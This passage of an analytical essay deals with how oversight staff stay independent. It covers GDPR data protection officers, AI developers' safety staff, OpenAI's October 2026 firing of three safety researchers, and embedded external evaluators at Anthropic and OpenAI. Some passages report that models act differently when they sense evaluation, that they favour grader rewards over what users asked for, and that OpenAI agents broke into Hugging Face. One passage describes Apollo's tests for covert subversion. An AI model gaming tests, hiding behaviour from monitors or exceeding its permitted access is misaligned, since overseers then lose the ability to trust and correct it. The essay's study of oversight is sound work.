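| Give no instructions | 14% said the officer received instructions on how to do the job |
| Don't dismiss or penalise the officer for doing the job | No more than 4.35% in any country reported this |
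| Let the officer report to top management | In four countries, 30% or more said they expected no such reporting |
| Avoid conflicting duties | 17% said the officer took part in decisions on using data, and 33% said the officer drafted or carried out impact assessments |

(The percentages are medians of the national results, except in the rows on resources, dismissal and reporting.)

Organisations answered more favourably than officers did. On average, 61% of organisations said they followed the officer's opinions very well, compared with 47% of officers, and 55% of organisations but only 40% of officers said that the officer always had enough information. Most regulators surveyed only organisations or only officers, so differences between countries may explain part of these gaps.

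The low figure for dismissals and penalties may mean that the protection works, that officers gave their employers little reason to retaliate, or that employers did not admit to retaliating. The EDPB itself warns about the last possibility.

An employer can also put pressure on an officer without dismissing them. Among officers with a budget, 47% controlled it, and one regulator worried that those who didn't might hesitate to criticise their organisation for fear of cuts. Fewer than half of officers worked full time in the role. Some officers were outside contractors with so many clients that regulators doubted they could give each one enough time.

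Only 35% of organisations said they always recorded their reasons for rejecting an officer's advice. Without a record, neither a regulator nor a new officer can easily tell whether the previous officer failed to object or the organisation rejected the advice.

When the European Data Protection Board announced the results in its *Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024), it called them encouraging but said that too many officers still lacked the conditions they needed. The encouraging results deserve some caution because they rely heavily on employers' own accounts.

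### How officers see their loyalties

Thomas Spaeing, head of the German Association of Data Protection Officers, says in the IAPP article on Germany that an officer's main job is not to protect the company. In practice, officers also have to help their colleagues get things done. *The Data Protection Officer* (2022), a set of case studies by Ciclosi and Massacci, places them between people who audit a company's compliance and people who advise its managers. Officers can't audit well if they always find a way to say yes, but if they always say no, managers will soon stop inviting them to meetings.

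Colleagues may also push officers into doing work they are supposed to check. In focus groups for *Changes in Conducting Data Protection Risk Assessment and After GDPR implementation* (2023), practitioners complained that other staff thought anything related to data protection was the officer's responsibility. If an officer writes an impact assessment because nobody else will, they have to judge their own work. The auditing experiments by Moore and colleagues suggest they may judge it too favourably.

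The Law Society of Ireland's *Too many hats* points out that an in-house lawyer who is also the data protection officer has duties to the employer as a client, which can conflict with an officer's freedom to act. LH held both roles at Leistritz, though the German court didn't ask the CJEU whether they were compatible.

In interviews for *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026), privacy professionals said they thought people's interests were neglected during impact assessments. This is some evidence that they had not fully adopted their employers' views, because someone who had would be less likely to notice the neglect. The finding fits better with the explanation that officers see the problem but lack the time or power to fix it. However, the people who agreed to an interview may have been unusually concerned about privacy.

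*DPO survey*, by the Austrian privacy campaign group noyb, offers similar evidence. In it, 74% of data protection professionals inside companies said that regulators would find significant violations at an average company. According to PPC Land's *Data protection authorities not effectively enforcing GDPR, study finds*, officers also reported pressure to put business interests first, and 56% of respondents found it hard to persuade marketing departments to make the necessary changes. But the 74% refers to an average company, and an officer could easily believe that most companies break the law while being too generous to their own.

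None of these studies shows whether officers change over time. *We Are Not There Yet* (2023), another interview study, says that research is still needed on how officers function inside organisations. The regulators did ask in their questionnaire how long officers were appointed for, but some respondents gave the expected length of the appointment and others the time already served. A clearer question would have let the regulators compare new and long-serving officers.

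### Developments in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 Norway's regulator published a decision fining a company 4 million kroner (about €333,000) over the position of its data protection officer. According to Mondaq's *DPOs Can Wear Many Hats, But Not All* (2025), the officer also had a legal role that may have influenced the company's decisions about data. The company had not formally assessed whether the two roles conflicted, or properly documented the extra duties. The regulator began its inspection in 2021, so an officer in this position could wait years for help.

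The European Commission has also proposed changing the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. noyb's *GDPR Omnibus* objects that the changes would narrow the definition of personal data, restrict people's right to see their data and make it easier to train AI on personal data. A narrower definition would give officers less to monitor even if their legal protections stayed the same.

PPC Land's *GDPR pros want less paperwork, not fewer rights* reports that 510 officers answered noyb's July 2025 survey, and that most wanted to cut documentation rather than people's rights. This is a mild sign that officers don't simply share companies' interest in weaker rules, but noyb recruited respondents through its own social media accounts and newsletter, so many of them probably already sympathised with it.

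The EDPB noted that some officers were also taking on new roles under the EU's recent digital laws, including the AI Act, and recommended updating its guidance on conflicts of interest. For instance, an officer who helps a company decide how to deploy an AI system might later have to review how that system uses personal data.

### What the protections reach

The GDPR deals most directly with orders and retaliation. It also addresses isolation and lack of resources, but a company's failures there can be harder to see than a firing. Suppose a product team spends six months designing a feature and sends the officer the plans on Thursday for a Monday launch. The team has technically consulted the officer, who must now approve the plans quickly or become the person who delayed the launch. Proving that the team broke the law would require a record of when it made the main decisions and whether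 it asked the officer first.

The law does little about selection. Candidates need expert knowledge, but the employer can pick the most accommodating of several qualified people.

The GDPR also does little about socialisation, since it doesn't require rotation or regular time away from the company. Contact with the public could help remind officers whom they are supposed to protect. But if they see the marketing team every day and hear from customers only through occasional complaints, the marketing team will probably influence them more.

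### Safety officers at AI developers

An AI developer may need a data protection officer, whose legal protection covers work on personal data. That protection doesn't extend to a colleague who decides whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Whistleblower laws may protect that colleague for reporting a danger, which is different from giving them a right to be consulted before a launch.

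Developers have created some safety posts voluntarily. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy provided for a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approved relevant decisions on training and deploying models. The officer also received reports of possible violations of the policy by the company, and had to tell the board about violations that posed serious risks. Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer.

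This combination looks like a conflict of interests under the standard in X-FAB, because a senior executive who helped decide how to build and release models also oversaw whether those decisions followed the rules. A co-founder also has much more at stake in the company's success than an ordinary employee. But Kaplan could refuse to approve a launch, while a data protection officer can only advise against one. A developer could leave the decision to an executive and give a separate officer the right to see the evidence early, advise the board and receive written reasons if the executive disagrees.

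## Safety, ethics and policy staff employed by AI developers

A developer's safety staff have a weaker position than a data protection officer. They mostly advise executives who make the final decision, and in the United States their employer can generally dismiss them without giving a reason.

Drift is also harder to define for in-house staff, because a developer's employees are supposed to want the company to do well, while a bank examiner is not supposed to share the bank's interests. A useful test is whether someone who would have objected to a launch in their first year would still object in their third, on the same facts. Researchers don't appear to have followed anyone at an AI developer long enough to find out. The available evidence comes from interviews, resignations and a bitter dispute at OpenAI in October 2026.

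### The jobs

Safety evaluators test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. At OpenAI, Mikita Balesni worked on alignment evaluations, which test whether a model does what its developers intend. He also studied how well people can monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working through a problem. Other safety staff turn test results into an argument for or against a launch. Jasmine Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

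Responsible-AI staff look for harms such as discrimination in a company's products. User-safety staff decide, for instance, how a chatbot should answer someone who mentions suicide, and handle reports of abuse. Both groups usually need a product team to make the changes they want. Policy staff represent the company in meetings with regulators and legislators.

Some employees also deal with outside assessors. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR when it investigated how OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. He was also a safety researcher with his own strong views about monitoring, so he had reasons to want METR to see more than some of his managers wanted it to see.

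### What ties them to the employer

Developers pay many of their staff partly in shares, which usually vest (become the employee's property) over several years. Suppose a safety researcher receives $4 million in shares that vest evenly over four years, and after one year she considers opposing a launch. A delay that cut the company's value by 1% would cost her $40,000 on paper. If the company fired her, she would lose $3 million in unvested shares, so even a 5% chance of dismissal would have an expected cost of $150,000. Judging by this invented example, shares put pressure on safety staff mainly by making dismissal expensive, and much less by making them care about the share price.

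Confidentiality terms can extend this pressure after staff leave. Until 2024 OpenAI's exit papers included a promise not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance there, refused to sign when he left that year, and said he had expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. In May 2024 OpenAI dropped the clause from its standard papers and released most former employees from it, according to Portfolio.hu's *Visszavonta vitatott kilépési záradékát az OpenAI* (2024). The company said it had never taken anyone's vested shares and never would, but employees who had read the old papers couldn't have known that.

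Belief in the company's mission may be a stronger tie than money for people who took the job because they worry about AI. In a reply that Mowshowitz reprinted, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a responsible company can raise standards across the industry, and can do so far more effectively from the frontier. An employee who accepts this has a sincere, public-spirited reason to let a doubtful launch go ahead, because the company would lose its influence if it fell behind. She may be as worried about AI as ever, and the argument looks stronger the more dangerous she thinks a rival's models would be.

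However, a mission can also give staff grounds for objecting. After OpenAI fired them, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to its safety committees that the company "was much more than a job for us" and urged their former colleagues to keep holding it to its mission (*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, 2026). Questionnaires like those that researchers gave to auditors would therefore need separate questions about the mission and the management, because someone could sincerely say "we" about OpenAI and still persistently criticise it.

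Safety staff are also influenced by colleagues at other organisations. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Before joining or rejoining OpenAI, the three helped start a paper on monitoring chains of thought, whose co-authors included leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. This wider network gives safety staff other people whose approval they can seek and other places to work, but it also makes employers question their loyalty.

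### What ethics staff told interviewers

The older interview studies mostly cover ethics and responsible-AI staff at technology companies generally. In *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed "ethics owners", people responsible for putting ethics into practice inside Silicon Valley companies. The paper describes three beliefs that shaped their work: that talented engineers can solve problems themselves, that ethical problems have technical solutions, and that ethics has to fit what the market rewards. Ethics owners had to work within these beliefs while trying to change what their companies did.

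An employee who worries that a hiring tool treats older applicants unfairly will probably get further by proposing a fairness metric than by asking whether the company should sell the tool at all. After a few years of making the kind of argument that works, she might stop thinking of the other kind. This would be a form of drift, though she would experience it as getting better at her job. The interviews are not evidence that this happens, because nobody interviewed the same people again later.

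In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed about two dozen people who were trying to bring ethics into product development. They found three main obstacles. Companies organised work around launches, so ethics got lower priority. They rewarded what they could measure, which often excluded ethical improvements. They also reorganised teams so often that ethics staff kept losing the relationships and knowledge they relied on. Because companies had no dependable procedure for raising problems, individuals took a personal risk when they raised them, and people from marginalised backgrounds risked more.

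Frequent reorganisation amounts to accidental rotation. It breaks up friendships with product teams, at the usual cost in knowledge.

*It's about Power* (2023), a broader study by Widder, Zhen and colleagues, found much the same problem among people without "ethics" in their job titles. The researchers surveyed 115 people who worked in software and interviewed 21. Participants' concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist, but personal insecurity and company incentives limited what they could do. Even relatively powerful engineers often couldn't get a problem fixed.

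The findings of all three studies are more consistent with staff lacking power than with staff coming to share the developer's interests, because participants could still describe what was wrong. However, the most concerned people may have been the most likely to take part, as in the interviews of privacy professionals.

A petition is a more recent but cruder measure of opinion. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies called for a slowdown in the most advanced AI development so that safety work could catch up, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report. They included 394 OpenAI employees. Wang guessed that 8% to 10% of all staff at frontier developers had signed, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* (2026).

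The petition's signatories publicly asked for something that could delay their employers' products and reduce the value of their own shares. They weren't simply following their chief executives, because Sam Altman and Amodei didn't endorse pacing until September. But Wang estimates that about nine in ten employees didn't sign, and the petition doesn't show how many of them disagreed and how many were afraid to sign. Because the signatories are named, researchers could ask them in 2028 whether they would sign again, and compare those who stayed in the industry with those who left.

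### Who leaves and who stays

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when an organisation gets worse, the members who care most about quality are often the first to leave, which deprives it of its most effective critics. Loyalty can slow this, because loyal members stay and complain for longer. Such departures would leave a less critical staff, as at the Australian nursing-home agency that lost its tougher inspectors.

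Counting the safety staff who quit OpenAI in 2024 may overstate how many left in objection to the company. Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team working on the control of future AI systems, resigned in May and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". His co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, left the same month, and the company disbanded the team. John Schulman, a co-founder who had taken over responsibility for safety research, left for Anthropic in August. He said he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to technical work, and that a lack of support was not his reason for leaving, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI продовжує трясти* (2024).

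Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for more powerful AI, left that October. He explained that it is hard to be impartial about an organisation when you are part of it and work closely with its people every day. This is unusually direct testimony from an insider that he felt the influence of socialisation.

OpenAI still had outspoken staff after the departures, because it kept hiring. Balesni, Korbak and Wang, who all criticised it or warned about AI openly, joined or rejoined in 2025 or later. In September 2026 Balesni posted that he worked at OpenAI and thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (2026) reports both posts. At that point OpenAI was tolerating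 open criticism that many ordinary companies would not.

Their example shows that a developer can recruit critics faster than it loses them. It shows little about long service, because none of the three had spent two years at OpenAI since joining or rejoining it.

Some departures also only move a critic to a competitor. Leike and Schulman, both strict judges of OpenAI's safety work, left for Anthropic and so stayed in the industry. Other staff leave to speak freely. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, did so in September 2026, when he warned that the leading developers were "gaming with our lives". METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had shocked him days earlier, so outside evaluators can apparently influence a developer's staff as well as be influenced by them.

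Resignations are good evidence only about the people who resign. The thousands who stay may be comfortable, frightened, waiting for their shares to vest, or convinced that they do more good inside the company.

### The October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI confirmed on 1 October 2026 that it had dismissed three people, whom news reports soon identified as Korbak, Balesni and Wang. The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026), a *Wall Street Journal* investigation republished by Hindustan Times.

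Over the summer the researchers had been involved in two arguments about what outsiders should know. One concerned METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak raised concerns that METR wouldn't get enough access. OpenAI eventually allowed a limited inquiry, and METR brought in Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety group Redwood Research, to help analyse the logs. Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

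The other argument was about new model designs that might reason more powerfully while writing down fewer of their steps. Greenblatt had drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs, and Balesni helped write a similar one inside OpenAI. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, then gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to discuss the subject.

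On 1 September *The Information*, a technology publication, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that revealed less of the model's thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused", but within weeks the company began looking for a leak. Security staff called in several people, including the three researchers, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had set their messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI summoned all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them.

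| Employee | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, including through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the policies during the investigation |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details and kept his managers informed |
| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, asked IT to remove it, and reported the sensitive email she opened by mistake |

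All three safety researchers fired by OpenAI deny sharing confidential information outside the company or leaking to *The Information*. Korbak believes he was really fired because he had spent months warning about the loss of monitoring. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). He later said part of him hoped it was only a badly run investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* (2026).

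OpenAI says an investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers described in their letter. Its research leaders said the decision was unrelated to raising safety concerns, and that they would remain extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) includes the full statement. The company told NPR that each of the three had broken policy more than once. It told the *Journal* that it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings. It also said it didn't object to Wang's access to the email account in itself.

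### What is established

Neither side disputes that Korbak's job included talking to METR, or that some of the conversations with Greenblatt took place on Signal. OpenAI has not published what information the researchers allegedly mishandled, who received it, or which rule they are accused of breaking. Nobody has publicly shown who leaked to *The Information*. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies being the source.

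OpenAI's statements differ on whether contact with evaluators contributed to the firings. *The Straits Times* reports that the violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and KJZZ reports OpenAI's view that the mishandling went "beyond" such work. But *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not link the firings to METR when it described a pattern of misconduct to *Fortune*.

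The two accounts are more compatible than the public argument suggests. OpenAI could have fired Korbak for how he dealt with evaluators, as he says it told him, and also sincerely regarded that conduct as a breach of information policy. The main question is whether he passed on something he knew he shouldn't, or did what colleagues had always done and found that the rules had changed. Korbak and colleagues wrote that policies were "being developed in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's "clear policies". The answer could also differ between the three, since Wang's case, as she describes it, didn't involve evaluators.

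Disappearing messages make this harder to settle. Korbak calls them a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, which seems fair. But they also removed the record that might have cleared him, and a company looking for a leak will naturally find them suspicious. OpenAI also had other reasons to be nervous, since police had arrested a man weeks earlier who was accused of bugging its sensitive meetings, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). Even Anthropic keeps its model architectures from METR's team.

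OpenAI's history makes outsiders less willing to take its word. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* (2024) reported that the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner says that he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that OpenAI really fired him for sending the board a security warning. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI made itself look worse by telling Aschenbrenner exactly which action got him fired. If so, OpenAI now has a reason to keep quiet whether its case is strong or weak, so its silence isn't much evidence either way.

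This looks more like the employer's distrust of boundary staff that Adams described than drift towards the developer. Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him. METR could do its work only if someone at OpenAI was willing to argue for its access. That willingness is easy to mistake for divided loyalty, though sometimes the loyalty is divided.

### The effect on colleagues

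Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. Wang worries that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". These reports all come from the dismissed researchers, who have an interest in showing that OpenAI did harm. Current staff had said almost nothing publicly, perhaps because they were frightened, or perhaps because they thought the company was right and didn't want to discuss a personnel matter.

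OpenAI's firing of three people for mishandling information seems likely to make other staff more guarded with outsiders, even if the company acted properly. Employees who don't know what the three did can't tell which of their own habits could get them fired, so the safe response is to say less to everyone outside. Whoever takes over a job like Korbak's may be more guarded with evaluators from the first day, and an observer who compared the new person with the old one could easily mistake this caution for capture.

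OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety groups. Publishing such rules would be an easy way to reduce the fear. Mowshowitz reports that the three regard the terms of OpenAI's November agreements with outside assessors as a retreat from Altman's earlier promise. Those assessors also depend on what employees are willing to tell them.

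### Legal protection for staff who report risks

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, is the American law most directly aimed at this problem. It bars developers of frontier models from retaliating against a covered employee who reports what she has reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. If she shows that the report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell anyone who uses it what they are doing about the report.

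The definitions are narrow. A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This probably includes most safety evaluators but not contractors or most policy and responsible-AI staff. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A user-safety employee who believes a chatbot is harming vulnerable people one at a time would have to rely on other laws, such as California's general protection for employees who report illegal conduct.

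SB 53 also protects reports only if they go to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate. It doesn't cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR. Balesni's discussions with executives might therefore be protected if he described a sufficiently serious danger, but the same warning sent to Greenblatt probably wouldn't be. Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger law than the one California passed.

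European protection is broader in some ways. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and since August 2026 it has applied to reports of violations of the AI Act. Once a worker shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the employer has to justify its action. She can also go public in some circumstances, such as when the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. But the directive protects reports about breaches of law, so it helps less with a risk that no rule addresses. A researcher in San Francisco would probably also struggle to use it to get her job back.

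US federal law protects people who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, but being reckless with a dangerous model may not be illegal, so reporting it may not be protected. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if the company had broken no law. It would let them seek reinstatement and double back pay. Like SB 53, it would mainly protect reports made to government or within the company.

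These laws would help someone who knows of a grave danger and reports it to the right office. Korbak's dispute with OpenAI, however, arose from routine work, where he had to decide each week how much to tell an evaluator the company had invited in. An employee in that position needs written permission to share information more than a right to sue, because the evaluation will be long over before a court decides whether she should have kept her job.

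## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei pledged first, on 12 September, in an essay arguing that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. He wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". The same day, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access". Within days OpenAI added that evaluators should have editorial independence, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express.

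On 18 September, more than 100 AI researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter on the conditions for embedding evaluators. By mid-October it had more than 200 signatories. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that the letter asked for evaluators who are "meaningfully independent". The day the letter came out, Anthropic announced that its first embedded evaluator would be part of Accenture, a consulting company, and that Anthropic would pay for the work.

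Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a few organisations control oversight. At the end of September, Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. This one-page voluntary agreement includes independent evaluation but contains no instructions for carrying it out, so the companies and the evaluators had to negotiate the details.

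### Why evaluators want to be inside

Outside testing has usually focused on finished or nearly finished models. In November 2025 OpenAI said its work with outsiders included asking them to review how the company interprets risk and asking subject experts to probe a model directly. Tests of a finished model show how it behaves under test, but much less about how training produced that behaviour or what the model does when company staff use it before release.

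A model might learn in training that it earns rewards by passing tests, and so behave well whenever a task looks like a test. An outside tester would then see only good behaviour. An evaluator inside the company could compare checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different stages of training, to find out when the behaviour changed. The evaluator could also use records of internal use to see what the model did when nobody seemed to be testing it.

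Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers some evidence for this worry. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI found that models behave differently when aware of evaluation or oversight. It also found that as reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues, models can increasingly favour what a grader seems to reward over what the user asked for.

Embedding also gives evaluators more time. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, but spent six days there over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, though they considered the agents' judgement much worse than a human researcher's, according to Mother Jones. An evaluator who had worked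 at OpenAI for months would probably have known much sooner which records existed and whom to ask for them.

Anthropic says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Documents alone probably can't close it, because staff know things that nobody has written down. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots.

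### The talks over what evaluators could publish

On 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish, according to Reuters, which cited two unnamed people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that published findings would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators would take what they learned to rivals. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed.

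To prevent leaks, the negotiators discussed having company employees watch the embedded teams at work, or barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. An employee who wanted to tell an evaluator about a problem would probably say less with a colleague watching. A ban on working at two developers would stop evaluators from comparing companies the way specialist bank examiners compare banks. METR later signed agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so any such ban can't apply to whole organisations, though it could still apply to individual staff.

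Both companies disputed parts of the Reuters account. Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said it had told returning evaluators that they control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. But it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models operate. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

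These answers don't flatly contradict the report, because a company can give up approval of a whole text and still control much of it through redactions, particularly if it decides what counts as confidential. Reuters also saw an existing contract that can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

Anthropic's rule for newcomers has a sensible purpose, since an evaluator who doesn't know the systems may get things wrong. But it also requires new evaluators to win Anthropic's trust while Anthropic can still reject their reports. This could favour accommodating evaluators, even if nobody at Anthropic intended it to.

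### Anthropic's three levels of access

On 15 October Anthropic announced that METR's team had started, and described three levels of access for outside evaluators. At the first level, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. At the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may dispute in public. At the third, they have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's. METR was the only evaluator at that level, according to UA.News.

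METR's six staff can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture, according to CNA.

The right to dispute redactions could be valuable. If METR wrote that a safeguard had failed and Anthropic removed the paragraph explaining how, METR could tell readers that the missing paragraph supported its conclusion and that it thought the removal unjustified, without revealing the paragraph's contents. Readers would know that the published evidence looked weaker than the evidence METR had seen. METR has also said that its report will describe the scope of its work, its access and other limits.

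The exclusion of model architecture is harder to assess. Anthropic has an obvious commercial reason for it, but architecture can also matter for safety. The dispute at OpenAI before the October dismissals was partly about designs that might reason more powerfully while writing down fewer steps. An evaluator who can't see a model's architecture might still notice that its written reasoning had become shorter or less informative, but would find it harder to tell why.

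SecureBio has a much narrower job, reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report after a pilot review of an earlier report. Reuters initially reported that SecureBio was at the first level, where evaluators need permission to publish. The correction to Soni's *Anthropic accorde à un évaluateur externe de METR un accès* explains that Anthropic then deleted this detail from its post and Reuters removed it from its story, so it is unclear whether SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

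Anthropic also said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. That is a reasonable way to build up a new arrangement, but it gives SecureBio a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic while reviewing the company's work.

### Accenture's paid role

Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will evaluate Anthropic's models and red-team them (try to make them misbehave). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly because it considers the work urgent, but says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

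The researchers' letter rules out pay that depends on an evaluator's findings, and nothing suggests that Accenture's does. But Accenture already had a commercial partnership with Anthropic, announced in December 2025, to help businesses adopt Claude. Accenture therefore earns money from customers' confidence in the models its staff will evaluate, which seems to conflict with the letter's condition on other business.

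Accenture's size gives it some protection. Even if Anthropic's entire $200 million a year went to Accenture, it would make up only about 0.3% of the company's annual revenue of about $70 billion. A small nonprofit would find it much harder to lose a client of that size. But the people who run the Anthropic account would have much more to lose than Accenture as a whole. Enron provided well under 1% of Arthur Andersen's worldwide revenue in 2000, but it was a very large client for the Houston office that handled its audit.

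Accenture's own planned investment also ties it to Anthropic, because the investment would lose some of its value if Anthropic ended the relationship. By mid-October the two companies were still working out what Faculty's evaluators could see and how they would report. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. Outsiders can't tell how well the terms protect that trust until the terms are public.

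### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI divided its first embedded assessments among four organisations and gave each a specific task. It announced the assessments on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, which Apollo calls subversion. Apollo will test four claims by OpenAI: that training did not encourage subversion, that tough tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that anyone monitoring a model's reasoning could detect it. Apollo will publish two reports.

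METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can choose its own priorities and experiments within that run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is less than METR proposed. According to Mowshowitz, METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, and gave the Hugging Face attack as an example. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on its scope.

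*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms on which Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will assess how good OpenAI's own alignment evaluations are. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw chains of thought and many transcripts from earlier training and testing. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. OpenAI can also refuse requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

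Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also relays a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence, but its owners could still gain a lot from a later sale to the company it is assessing.

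OpenAI's protocols also provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. These bear more on career hopes than on friendship.

### Talking to employees

OpenAI controls much of the contact between assessors and its staff. Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. According to the NPR report, if anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none had access to OpenAI's internal Slack.

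Even an approved conversation has limited use in a published report. Suppose an engineer tells one of Apollo's assessors that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way, perhaps from the system's logs. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions.

There is a fair reason for attestation, since an employee may be mistaken and a public report shouldn't present gossip as fact. But the rule also lets management decide whether to confirm an employee's account of management's failings. It works best when written records exist, because Apollo then doesn't need the attestation. It helps much less when a manager has told staff in person not to write something down.

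The approved list may also prevent such conversations. An employee who isn't on it can't raise a concern with Apollo in confidence, because Apollo would have to tell OpenAI before discussing its substance. After the October dismissals, many people would probably keep quiet.

### A retreat from the pledge

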